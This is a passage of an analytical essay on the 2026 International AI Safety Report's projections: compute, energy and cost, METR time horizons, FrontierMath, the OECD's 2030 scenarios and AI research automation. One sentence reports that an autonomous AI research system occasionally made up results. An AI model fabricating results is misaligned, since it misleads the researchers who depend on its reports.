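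The lower estimate was already hard to reconcile with the Interim Report, which described a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a training run of around 100 times GPT-4's compute. The 2025 Report's projection for 2030 is a hundred times larger. To fit such a run into 5 GW, developers would need about twenty times as much computation per unit of power capacity, through more efficient chips or longer runs. Chips have become roughly 30% more energy-efficient each year, or only about fivefold over six years. With no other savings, the run would need about 20 GW. The revised range is closer to this, although it still seems to assume some further savings.

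Despite the higher estimate, Bengio and colleagues conclude that energy will probably not limit growth in compute before the end of the decade. They judge that the United States is building enough power supply, and enough connections between data centres in different regions, for training runs "on the scale of 10 GW". But their estimate goes up to 16 GW, and this argument doesn't cover the upper end.

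Planned data centres are also much smaller than a 10 GW training run would require. The 2026 Report mentions one of 1.2 GW for OpenAI's Stargate project and one of more than 2 GW for Meta in Louisiana. A 10 GW run would have to spread across several sites of that size, with chips exchanging information over long distances. Limited power at each site would therefore make it harder to link the chips.

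AI's total electricity demand looks easier to meet than the demand of a single training run. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, the median expert forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. That would be a large new load, but power companies can spread it over many places.

### Who will pay for it?

In 2024, Bengio wrote that large technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The 2026 Report focuses more on whether they will want to. The largest runs already cost about $500 million in compute alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion, while many businesses are struggling to use AI effectively. Bengio and colleagues say it is unknown whether investment will continue at similar levels, and they consider this a major reason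 future capabilities are uncertain.

A rough calculation supports their concern. According to the 2025 Report, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. So if compute per training run grows 5x a year, the cost of a run rises about 3.7x a year. If a run costs $500 million at the start, a run three years later would use 125 times as much compute and cost about $25 billion. After five years, it would use about 3,000 times as much and cost about $350 billion. Faster improvements in chips would lower both costs.

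Money could stop the trend well before electricity or chips do. Growth of 125x would cost $25 billion, less than half of the $65 billion that Meta announced for AI infrastructure, whereas 3,000x would cost $350 billion, most of the $500 billion that OpenAI announced. Those budgets also have to pay for research and for serving customers, so no company could spend all of it on one model. On these numbers, 125x looks affordable by 2030 if AI products earn enough, but 3,000x looks very difficult unless compute becomes much cheaper.

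Better algorithms would offset some of the effect of a fall in investment, but perhaps not much. In the Interim Report, Bengio warned that slower growth in training resources might also slow the search for better techniques. Researchers find such techniques by running experiments, and Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. A company that cut its compute budget would probably have to cut those experiments too.

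## How does the report project what AI systems will be able to do?

Growth in compute doesn't show which abilities AI systems will gain, so projecting those abilities takes separate measurements. In the main text of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues give two numerical projections, one for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete and one for scores on the FrontierMath test. They add that projections for other fields are scarce. By late 2026, progress on software tasks was faster than they had assumed.

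### How METR measures a time horizon

The software projection extends a trend that METR published in March 2025, two months after the 2025 Report. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its researchers wanted a single scale for comparing models from 2019 and 2025, but models soon reach the top scores on ordinary tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the time humans take to complete a task as its scale.

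The study used 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, including a 56-minute task to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The last seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

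METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow ones). The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and recorded each run as a success or a failure.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

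p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and p is 50%. If β is 0.8, a task twice as long has a success rate of about 36%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. In the best fit, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

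A two-hour horizon means that an AI agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR ignores how long the agent takes. People often misread these figures as the time an agent can work without supervision, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, warns against this.

### From half an hour to several days

Bengio and colleagues report that the best AI agents complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and tasks of just over two hours with 50% success. These figures fit METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Forum user tdko listed METR's results at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, as 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

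If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every seven months, Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 and days-long projects by the end of the decade. They don't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the horizon after n months is 30 × 2^(n/7) minutes. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of four months, which is closer to METR's more recent measurements.

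| End of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2026 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 2027 | 5 hours | 32 hours |
| 2028 | 18 hours | 256 hours |
| 2029 | 58 hours | about 2,000 hours |
| 2030 | 190 hours | about 16,000 hours |

The seven-month column supports the Report's "days-long" wording for the start of 2030, when the horizon would be 58 hours, or about seven working days. By the end of that year, it would be 190 hours, which is more than a working month (167 hours). The compute projections are also ambiguous about whether "2030" means the start or the end of the year.

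The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. If the true starting value were 15 minutes instead of 30, every date in the seven-month column would be seven months later. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the result for the end of 2027 by six and the result for the end of 2029 by 35. With four-month doubling, AI systems would be completing tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by the end of 2029. No one has tested AI systems on tasks close to that length, so the bottom of the four-month column mainly shows how quickly small differences in the rate compound.

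Kwa and colleagues did their own extrapolation. Their central estimate was that AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, because the trend could change and the tasks may not represent real work. Recent progress looked faster. Among models from 2024 alone, the horizon doubled every 143 days, and continuing the 2024–2025 trend brought the one-month horizon forward to around 2027. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it rested on only seven leading models.

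Bengio and colleagues based their projection on the slower, long-run rate and the stricter success rate. Both choices are defensible, and together they make the projection cautious. Alongside the projection, they don't say how much sooner the dates would come at the faster rate.

### What would a stricter standard change?

The 2026 Report's main warning about its projection is that 80% success is probably too low for AI systems to work autonomously in many professions, and that reaching a high enough rate may require innovations. Elsewhere, the report says that agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, although most workplaces would consider a system that fails one time in five unreliable.

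The success curve gives a rough estimate of the time horizon at a stricter standard. GPT-5's curve passes through 50% at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, which implies that it reaches 95% at about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues caution that they have too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates, so the true figure could be quite different.

If the 95% horizon doubles as fast as the others, though, the stricter standard only pushes back the projected dates. The gap between four minutes and 25 minutes is a little under three doublings, or about 19 months at the seven-month rate. The need for innovations would be a bigger obstacle if the 95% horizon were growing more slowly than the 80% one, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it is.

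On METR's two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 timed human attempts (51%) succeeded. An AI success rate of 50% or 80% therefore looks better when compared with the people in the study than with an employee who always succeeds.

The chapter's technical supplement gives a more pessimistic figure, that models with a 50% success rate on tasks that take 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. This doesn't fit the method, because a curve through the supplement's own numbers (80% at 20 to 30 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours) gives about 40% at four hours. Models may have done worse on the particular four-hour tasks tested than the curve predicts, but the supplement doesn't explain the difference.

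### How different is real work?

Bengio and colleagues also warn that METR's tasks lack the "messy" features of real software work, such as limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. They cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, quoting METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, software marks every answer, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

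Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks, even among tasks that took humans equally long. But performance improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks. This is decent evidence that messiness delays a given ability without stopping the trend, so I think "almost nothing" is too strong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because software graded even the messiest of these tasks.

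Another difficulty is that a task's length depends on who does it. When METR tested its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. The projection of "days-long" work therefore refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer days. A task that takes a newcomer 58 hours might take an experienced member of the team between 3 and 12 hours.

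### Has the trend already sped up?

Five days before the 2026 Report came out, METR revised its measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks and more than doubles the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper:

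| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this change comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for newer ones. GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. But both sets of tasks show faster growth since 2024 than the seven-month rate, so that rate already understated current progress when the 2026 Report appeared.

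The faster growth might not last, for a statistical reason. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time humans need for it doubles. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

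This applies to the 2026 Report, because its projection for the end of 2027 is almost exactly that second step. Bengio and colleagues extended the trend in the 80% horizon just after the horizon had passed through the easy range.

But the 50% horizon has already crossed the harder range. METR's estimates rose from 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. If longer tasks were going to slow the trend, the slowdown should have started to show.

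### Beyond the longest tasks

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, which adds to the uncertainty.

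METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of it. On the web page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

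Even as a lower bound, 16 hours is ahead of the seven-month trend. Starting from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes in August 2025, that trend would reach 16 hours in about November 2026, half a year later than it was actually reached. Progress also surprised forecasters who had allowed for some acceleration. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours soon afterwards, with most of the year still to go.

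All these are 50% horizons, while Bengio and colleagues made their projection at 80%. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of two to three hours in February 2026. The seven-month trend would give only 1.6 hours by the end of that year. But the ratio depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it could be larger for newer models. If it were ten, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be just over an hour. AI systems will probably complete hours-long tasks at 80% success before 2027–2028, and may do so already, but these measurements don't prove it.

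The projection of days-long tasks by 2030 is harder to judge. By May 2026, the best models had reached 50% success on tasks of 16 hours, or two working days, which barely counts as days-long. METR's old task set could not have measured whether models reach 80% success on tasks of 50 hours or more.

METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. This makes an early plateau less likely, but it doesn't show that the trend will hold for another four years.

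### The FrontierMath forecast

The mathematics projection relies on expert opinion instead of a fitted trend. It comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys at intervals, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and colleagues report that the experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems" by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

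That label is confusing because the 2026 Report's description of FrontierMath includes no undergraduate tier. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the hardest quarter are research questions that can take top mathematicians hours or days. The forecast most likely covers all three tiers together. The label would then distinguish them from Tier 4, an even harder set of problems that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added in July 2025.

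A score of 55% seemed far off when experts made the forecast. The best systems had scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025.

That was a gain of more than 20 percentage points in about a year. At the same pace, the best score would reach 55% around the end of 2026, so the forecast for 2027 roughly continues the trend. The forecast for 2030 is only 20 points higher than the one for 2027, which implies a marked slowdown.

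The mix of problems may explain this. If the forecast covers all three tiers, a system could reach 75% by solving everything except the research questions, which are the hardest tier. But models don't have to finish the easier tiers first. Bengio and colleagues report that 2025 models already showed some ability on the research questions, so a slowdown near 75% is far from certain.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they did so as a group for 2025. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts than people who expected it later. A median such as the panel's 55% can therefore hide a split between groups with very different expectations.

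### Work that a computer can't mark

Both projections cover problems whose answers a computer can often check. They can't show whether the gains will carry over to work without such checks, a question Bengio and colleagues left open.

METR's November assessment includes some tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, one of the 2026 Report's writers, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

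These results support the writers' doubts about how far the gains will spread, but they cover only two tasks and measure ability at a single moment. GPT-4's time horizon of about four minutes in 2023 would have looked equally unimpressive without the later measurements that revealed the trend, and there is no comparable series of measurements for judgement yet.

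## What are the four scenarios for 2030?

The 2026 Report's three possible paths give little detail about what AI systems could do in 2030, so Bengio and colleagues adopted four scenarios from the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis. The working paper came out on 3 February 2026, the same day as the 2026 Report, and doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

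### Four versions of 2030

If progress stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts and need detailed instructions and checking. They can't reliably learn new skills after training, and their memory works more like a notebook than a person's memory. Progress stalls in this scenario because present methods hit fundamental limits, compute runs short or investors pull out, and nobody finds a new idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Passenger aircraft speeds followed a similar pattern, rising quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.

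If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants. They reason at a researcher's level about well-structured problems in mathematics and science, and they handle clearly defined computer tasks that take people hours or days. Robots mostly stay in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. Larger models and more training in reasoning still help, but less than developers hoped, so investors put in less money. Similarly, researchers found new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until existing methods had produced most of what they could.

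If progress continues, AI systems become expert collaborators that can do many digital professional tasks that would take a person a month. People set the direction and the limits, and the systems work out the rest. The systems learn on the job to some extent, through stored notes and regular retraining. Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome many current weaknesses by improving existing methods or finding new ones. This scenario resembles Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

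If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work. They pursue broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change, and pick up new skills while in use. Robots do complex jobs in many industries, but still largely lag behind people except at jobs they were designed for. This scenario combines continued scaling, major algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI coding assistants. The analogue is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.

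Bengio and colleagues compare the AI systems in this last scenario to "human-level remote workers", which understates their abilities. In the fuller description by Hobbs and colleagues, the systems outperform experts in almost all forms of reasoning and work much faster than people do.

Technologies have followed all four patterns, but the analogues don't help much in predicting which one AI will follow. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which makes faster flight impractical for passengers. Researchers have no comparably firm reason to expect AI to level off at any particular point. Moore's law, the analogue for "continues", also describes slower growth than AI's, since AI time horizons have doubled more than three times as fast as transistor counts did.

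### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed experts, extrapolated trends and used foresight methods such as driver mapping, in which analysts list the forces that could speed up or hold back a development. They used information available up to October 2025. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios.

The team interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics. Among other things, it asked them how well they expected AI to perform by 2030, what it would still be unable to do reliably, and when, if ever, it would outperform people at most tasks with little or no human input.

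Most of these nine also helped to produce the 2026 Report, including Bengio and six of its senior advisers (Fredrik Heintz, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Stuart Russell and Álvaro Soto). Jonas Sandbrink works at the AI Security Institute, which provides much of the Report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has neither a listed role in the Report nor a post at an organisation that runs it. The Report's two lead writers also gave the OECD team input. The scenarios are therefore a more detailed version of views already in the Report, and their agreement with its overall range is weak evidence that the range is right.

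None of the nine was chosen for expertise in economics or finance, although a fall in investment is one of the main ways progress could stall or slow.

To describe abilities consistently, the team used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. One scale covers *metacognition*, the ability to evaluate one's own reasoning and judge how confident to be. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and illustrate each scenario instead of predicting test results.

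| Ability | Late 2024, and "stalls" | "Slows" | "Continues" | "Accelerates" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
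| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The starting scores reflect AI systems of late 2024, but the scenarios use them as the level of 2025, the year AI models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Either the scales are too coarse to register that year's progress, or the "stalls" scenario starts from too low a level.

The scenarios differ in how open questions turn out, such as whether larger models keep bringing useful gains, whether training in reasoning helps outside mathematics and programming, and whether developers can give AI systems a proper memory. Most of the answers are bad for progress in "stalls" and good for it in "accelerates". The team listed evidence for and against each scenario. In support of "slows", it noted that each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times more compute than the last, which makes continued scaling very expensive. Against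 it, the team cited a projection that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

All four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative speeds. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory stays poor, so a system that can plan a complicated project still fails when it has to retain something new. In "Simple Robots", overall progress slows while robots learn to cope with clutter and bad weather. The 2026 Report leaves out all eight variants and shows readers only AI as a whole improving at one of four speeds. This omission is a real loss because AI progress so far has been very uneven.

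### Plausible, but how likely?

Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD give no probabilities for the scenarios, arguing that the uncertainty is too great. The 2026 Report gives none either. Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible because the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them, a low standard that a scenario could meet with a probability of 5% or 60%.

A scenario could be included without all nine experts finding it plausible. Some thought AI could reach the "accelerates" level by 2030, while others doubted that it would match people even within several decades. Some, but apparently not all, considered a stall plausible.

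The experts agreed more closely on what they expected. The performance levels they described for 2030 matched "slows" and "continues", the middle two scenarios. The 2026 Report doesn't mention this, though it is the nearest thing to a ranking that the exercise produced. Nine people, most of them connected to the Report, are a weak basis for a forecast, but their expectations would still be useful to a government deciding how to divide its attention among the four scenarios.

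The team's own arguments also count against a complete stall. They consider it "likely" that researchers will find some useful algorithmic innovations by 2030, and that scaling will bring some improvement even if the returns are disappointing. The team seems to have included "Stalls" mainly because AI has been through long slumps before, and because money or political support could disappear.

AI progress could also combine these scenarios. For example, it might be rapid until 2027 and then stop, which would leave AI systems in 2030 far more capable than the "stalls" scenario describes.

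### How long a task could AI complete?

The scenarios differ most clearly in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and made a different assumption about how it would grow.

In the results for mid-2030, a day means 24 hours of work and a month means 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that many hours.

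| Scenario | Assumption about growth | OECD figure for mid-2030 | In eight-hour days | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Half a day | Give detailed instructions and context, check the results |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 days | Define the task, review important decisions |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 72 days | Set the direction and limits |
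| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | More than 91 days | Collaborate where necessary |

Each step up the table changes the human's job as well as the length of the task. In the "slows" scenario, a manager could hand over a week of programming to AI, but would have to specify it carefully and review the important choices. In the "continues" scenario, the manager could hand over a whole project and describe only the result they want.

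Software is the best-measured case, and other kinds of work start from very different levels. On a test of general computer use, the best AI systems had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a person less than two minutes. The OECD extrapolates this to 3 minutes in "stalls", 3 hours in "slows" and more than a month in "continues". The range is so wide because the estimated doubling time is only four months, an estimate based on far less data than the software trend. In driving, the distance between human interventions doubles much more slowly, about every 20 months, and "continues" and "accelerates" both give a figure of one day.

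In February 2026, the month the scenarios appeared, METR's best estimate was already three times the "stalls" figure for software. By May it was 16 hours, which even "accelerates" would not have reached until spring 2027. Part of the gap arose because METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5, but starting from the higher figure, "accelerates" would still not have reached 16 hours until around the end of 2026.

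This doesn't mean that the "accelerates" scenario is coming true, because its curve barely differs from the "continues" curve in the first year and a half, and it requires human-level performance in much more than programming. Progress could still stall, but a stall would now leave AI more capable than Hobbs and colleagues describe.

### Does a month fit the trend?

The "continues" scenario seems to contradict the 2026 Report's own trend line. On that trend, AI systems would complete days-long projects by the end of the decade, while the scenario has them doing tasks that take people a month.

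The difference comes mostly from the success rate. The OECD's 24 days is eight doublings from 137 minutes, which takes 56 months at the seven-month rate, from autumn 2025 to mid-2030. The same eight doublings give different results at different levels of reliability:

- At 50% success, 137 minutes grows to about 585 hours, or three and a half working months.
- At 80% success, the standard in the Report's own projection, 26 minutes grows to about 111 hours, or two-thirds of a working month.
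- At 95% success, starting from a rough estimate of four minutes for GPT-5, the result is about 17 hours, or two working days.

"A month" is a fair description of the trend at 80% success, and only slightly early, because the trend line reaches a full working month in about October 2030. But Hobbs and colleagues also write that the systems in this scenario finish such tasks "with high reliability", which the trend doesn't support. Completing month-long projects properly 19 times out of 20 by 2030 would require faster progress than "continues" implies, unless reliability on long tasks starts to improve faster than the time horizon.

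METR's recent measurements suggest that time horizons are doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 80% time horizon would reach a working month in autumn 2028, well over a year before the scenario's date. So if progress continues as it has since 2024, AI will probably be able to do more in 2030 than the "continues" scenario describes, at least in software.

### How much does AI research automation contribute?

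Automated research plays a smaller part in the scenarios than the 2026 Report's summary suggests. In the "accelerates" scenario, it is one of three causes, alongside scaling and breakthroughs, and is limited to "AI coding assistants". Progress could in principle accelerate this much with very little research automation, if people found enough new ideas. DNA sequencing, the scenario's historical analogue, became cheaper because people invented new methods, not because sequencing machines designed their successors.

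Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons why help from AI might not speed up research much. Faster programming won't help if scientists are waiting for compute to run their experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the "stalls" and "slows" scenarios, AI may not make programmers much more productive.

In the "continues" scenario, AI systems can carry out a month-long software project with little supervision by 2030. Much of AI research consists of such projects, so it seems odd that AI companies' own research wouldn't speed up noticeably. A shortage of compute might hold it back, but the scenario's description doesn't mention this. The scenario ends in mid-2030, so the consequences might appear only after that.

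None of the four scenarios describes a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next one with little human help. The curve behind "accelerates" does have the right shape for one. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on. However many doublings there are, they never add up to more than 70 months:

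7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70

Taken literally, the curve puts the time horizon at about 45 working years in mid-2030 and makes it infinite in about August 2031. These numbers are not forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues cut the curve off at a time horizon of one month because they assume the measure stops being useful beyond that.

They also call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the timing depends on it. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the "accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037, provided that the trend lasted that long. On this view, "continues" would reach the same point as "accelerates" about seven years later.

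### What the Report left out at the top

The OECD's "accelerates" scenario has a variant called "Superintelligence", in which AI systems are far beyond human level and exceed the most capable people at most or all tasks. They may work faster and on a larger scale, or do kinds of intellectual work that people can't do at all. They score above 5 on seven of the nine scales and exactly 5 on the two physical ones. The possible causes include breakthroughs by human researchers, research by AI systems and further scaling. In a less extreme variant, "Artificial General Intelligence", AI scores 5 on every scale.

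A scientific assessment could reasonably leave these variants out, because Hobbs and colleagues call both of them "speculative" and human-level AI by 2030 would already give governments more than enough to prepare for. But they also conclude that all of their scenarios and variants are plausible, and some of their experts thought superintelligence plausible by 2030. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues say only that AI could reach levels that "exceed human cognitive performance", not by how much.

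This makes the range lopsided. The bottom scenario, with almost no progress for nearly five years, is about as low as it could be, while the top one leaves out the most extreme outcome described as plausible in the source. People who see four options tend to look for the truth near the middle, which is between "slows" and "continues" here. If superintelligence were added as a fifth scenario, the middle would be "continues".

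### A British alternative

Published criticism of the four scenarios is hard to find. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set for British policymakers published four months later, differs from them at both ends of the range. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is listed among the British set's outside reviewers and advisers, so the two sets are not fully independent.

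The British set has five scenarios built on three speeds of AI progress, and progress doesn't stall in any of them. Even at the slowest speed, AI systems in 2030 are much more capable than those of 2026. They write nearly all code and, in fields such as software and cybersecurity, complete tasks that take an experienced person days. At the middle speed, where progress simply continues, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. This description is close to the label Bengio and colleagues gave their fastest scenario.

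The fastest British scenario, "Take-Off", covers a possibility that the OECD's four main scenarios leave out. In it, automated AI research sets off rapid "recursive improvements", in which AI systems repeatedly help to build better ones, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Government Office for Science also explains how progress could "continue" without speeding up, even when AI does much of the research. In its middle-speed scenario, AI automates much of AI research, but the returns diminish because compute and good data run short.

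The strongest argument for keeping a stall in the set is that it covers more than technical failure. Hobbs and colleagues include a collapse in investment, public resistance and government policy among its possible causes, all of which could happen even while AI systems do well on tests. The British scenarios exclude any intervention by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. They were also written after several more months of rapid gains, which made a plateau at the 2025 level much harder to defend. A stall that begins in 2027 or 2028 is still worth planning for, but neither set has a main scenario in which capabilities stop improving altogether at that point.

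## What does the report say could happen if AI does AI research?

The Interim Report of May 2024 covers the automation of AI research in a single paragraph. The February 2026 edition discusses it in the executive summary and in a separate subsection, where Bengio and colleagues write that "decades of progress could happen in years". The editions explain little about how AI would speed up progress this much. Whether it could happen depends mainly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

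### From one paragraph to the executive summary

The Interim Report says at the end of its section on algorithms that general-purpose AI "might be deployed to automate and accelerate AI R&D" (research and development). According to the report, specialised AI systems had already helped to develop algorithms. Language models wrote code, improved prompts, selected good training data, and produced examples for fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a model to its job) that people would otherwise have written. The report concludes only that the effect on AI progress becomes harder to predict as AI gets more capable.

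The Interim Report's section on jobs mentions "extremely rapid advancements", possibly to the point where AI matches or surpasses human experts at almost any cognitive task, and refers readers to the section on algorithms. That section describes steady gains in efficiency and contains the paragraph on automation, but it gives no argument for how these would lead to extremely rapid progress.

The 2025 Report lists more uses, including helping to design AI chips, choose training settings and suggest research ideas. More importantly, it gives a reason to expect a noticeable effect: engineering takes up more time than any other part of AI research and development, and programming is one of the things AI does best. But it doesn't describe a feedback loop, and it warns that very few researchers had studied how these uses would affect the pace of progress. Bengio repeated the point in his note on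 o3.

The First Key Update of October 2025 addresses this question only in passing. Bengio recommends watching AI's progress in mathematical reasoning, partly because this ability contributes to AI research. He mentions that researchers use AI to optimise algorithms and gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests select the best versions. He also describes a system that tried to do research on its own. Its papers had shallow literature reviews, many of its experiments failed, and it occasionally made up results. He concludes that AI systems are useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists".

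Four months later, the 2026 Report describes AI tools as a routine part of AI development. Developers use them to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. The report also presents the feedback loop for the first time as a possible cause of much faster progress, but says there is "minimal empirical understanding" of it.

Bengio and colleagues make their statement about decades of progress conditional on each advance also helping to produce the next one, so it isn't a forecast. They use it to explain why governments find it so hard to plan, and they give no reference for it. The acceleration it describes is much larger than the one in the forecasting study they cite a few lines earlier, which asked about six years of progress happening in two.

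### How the loop would work

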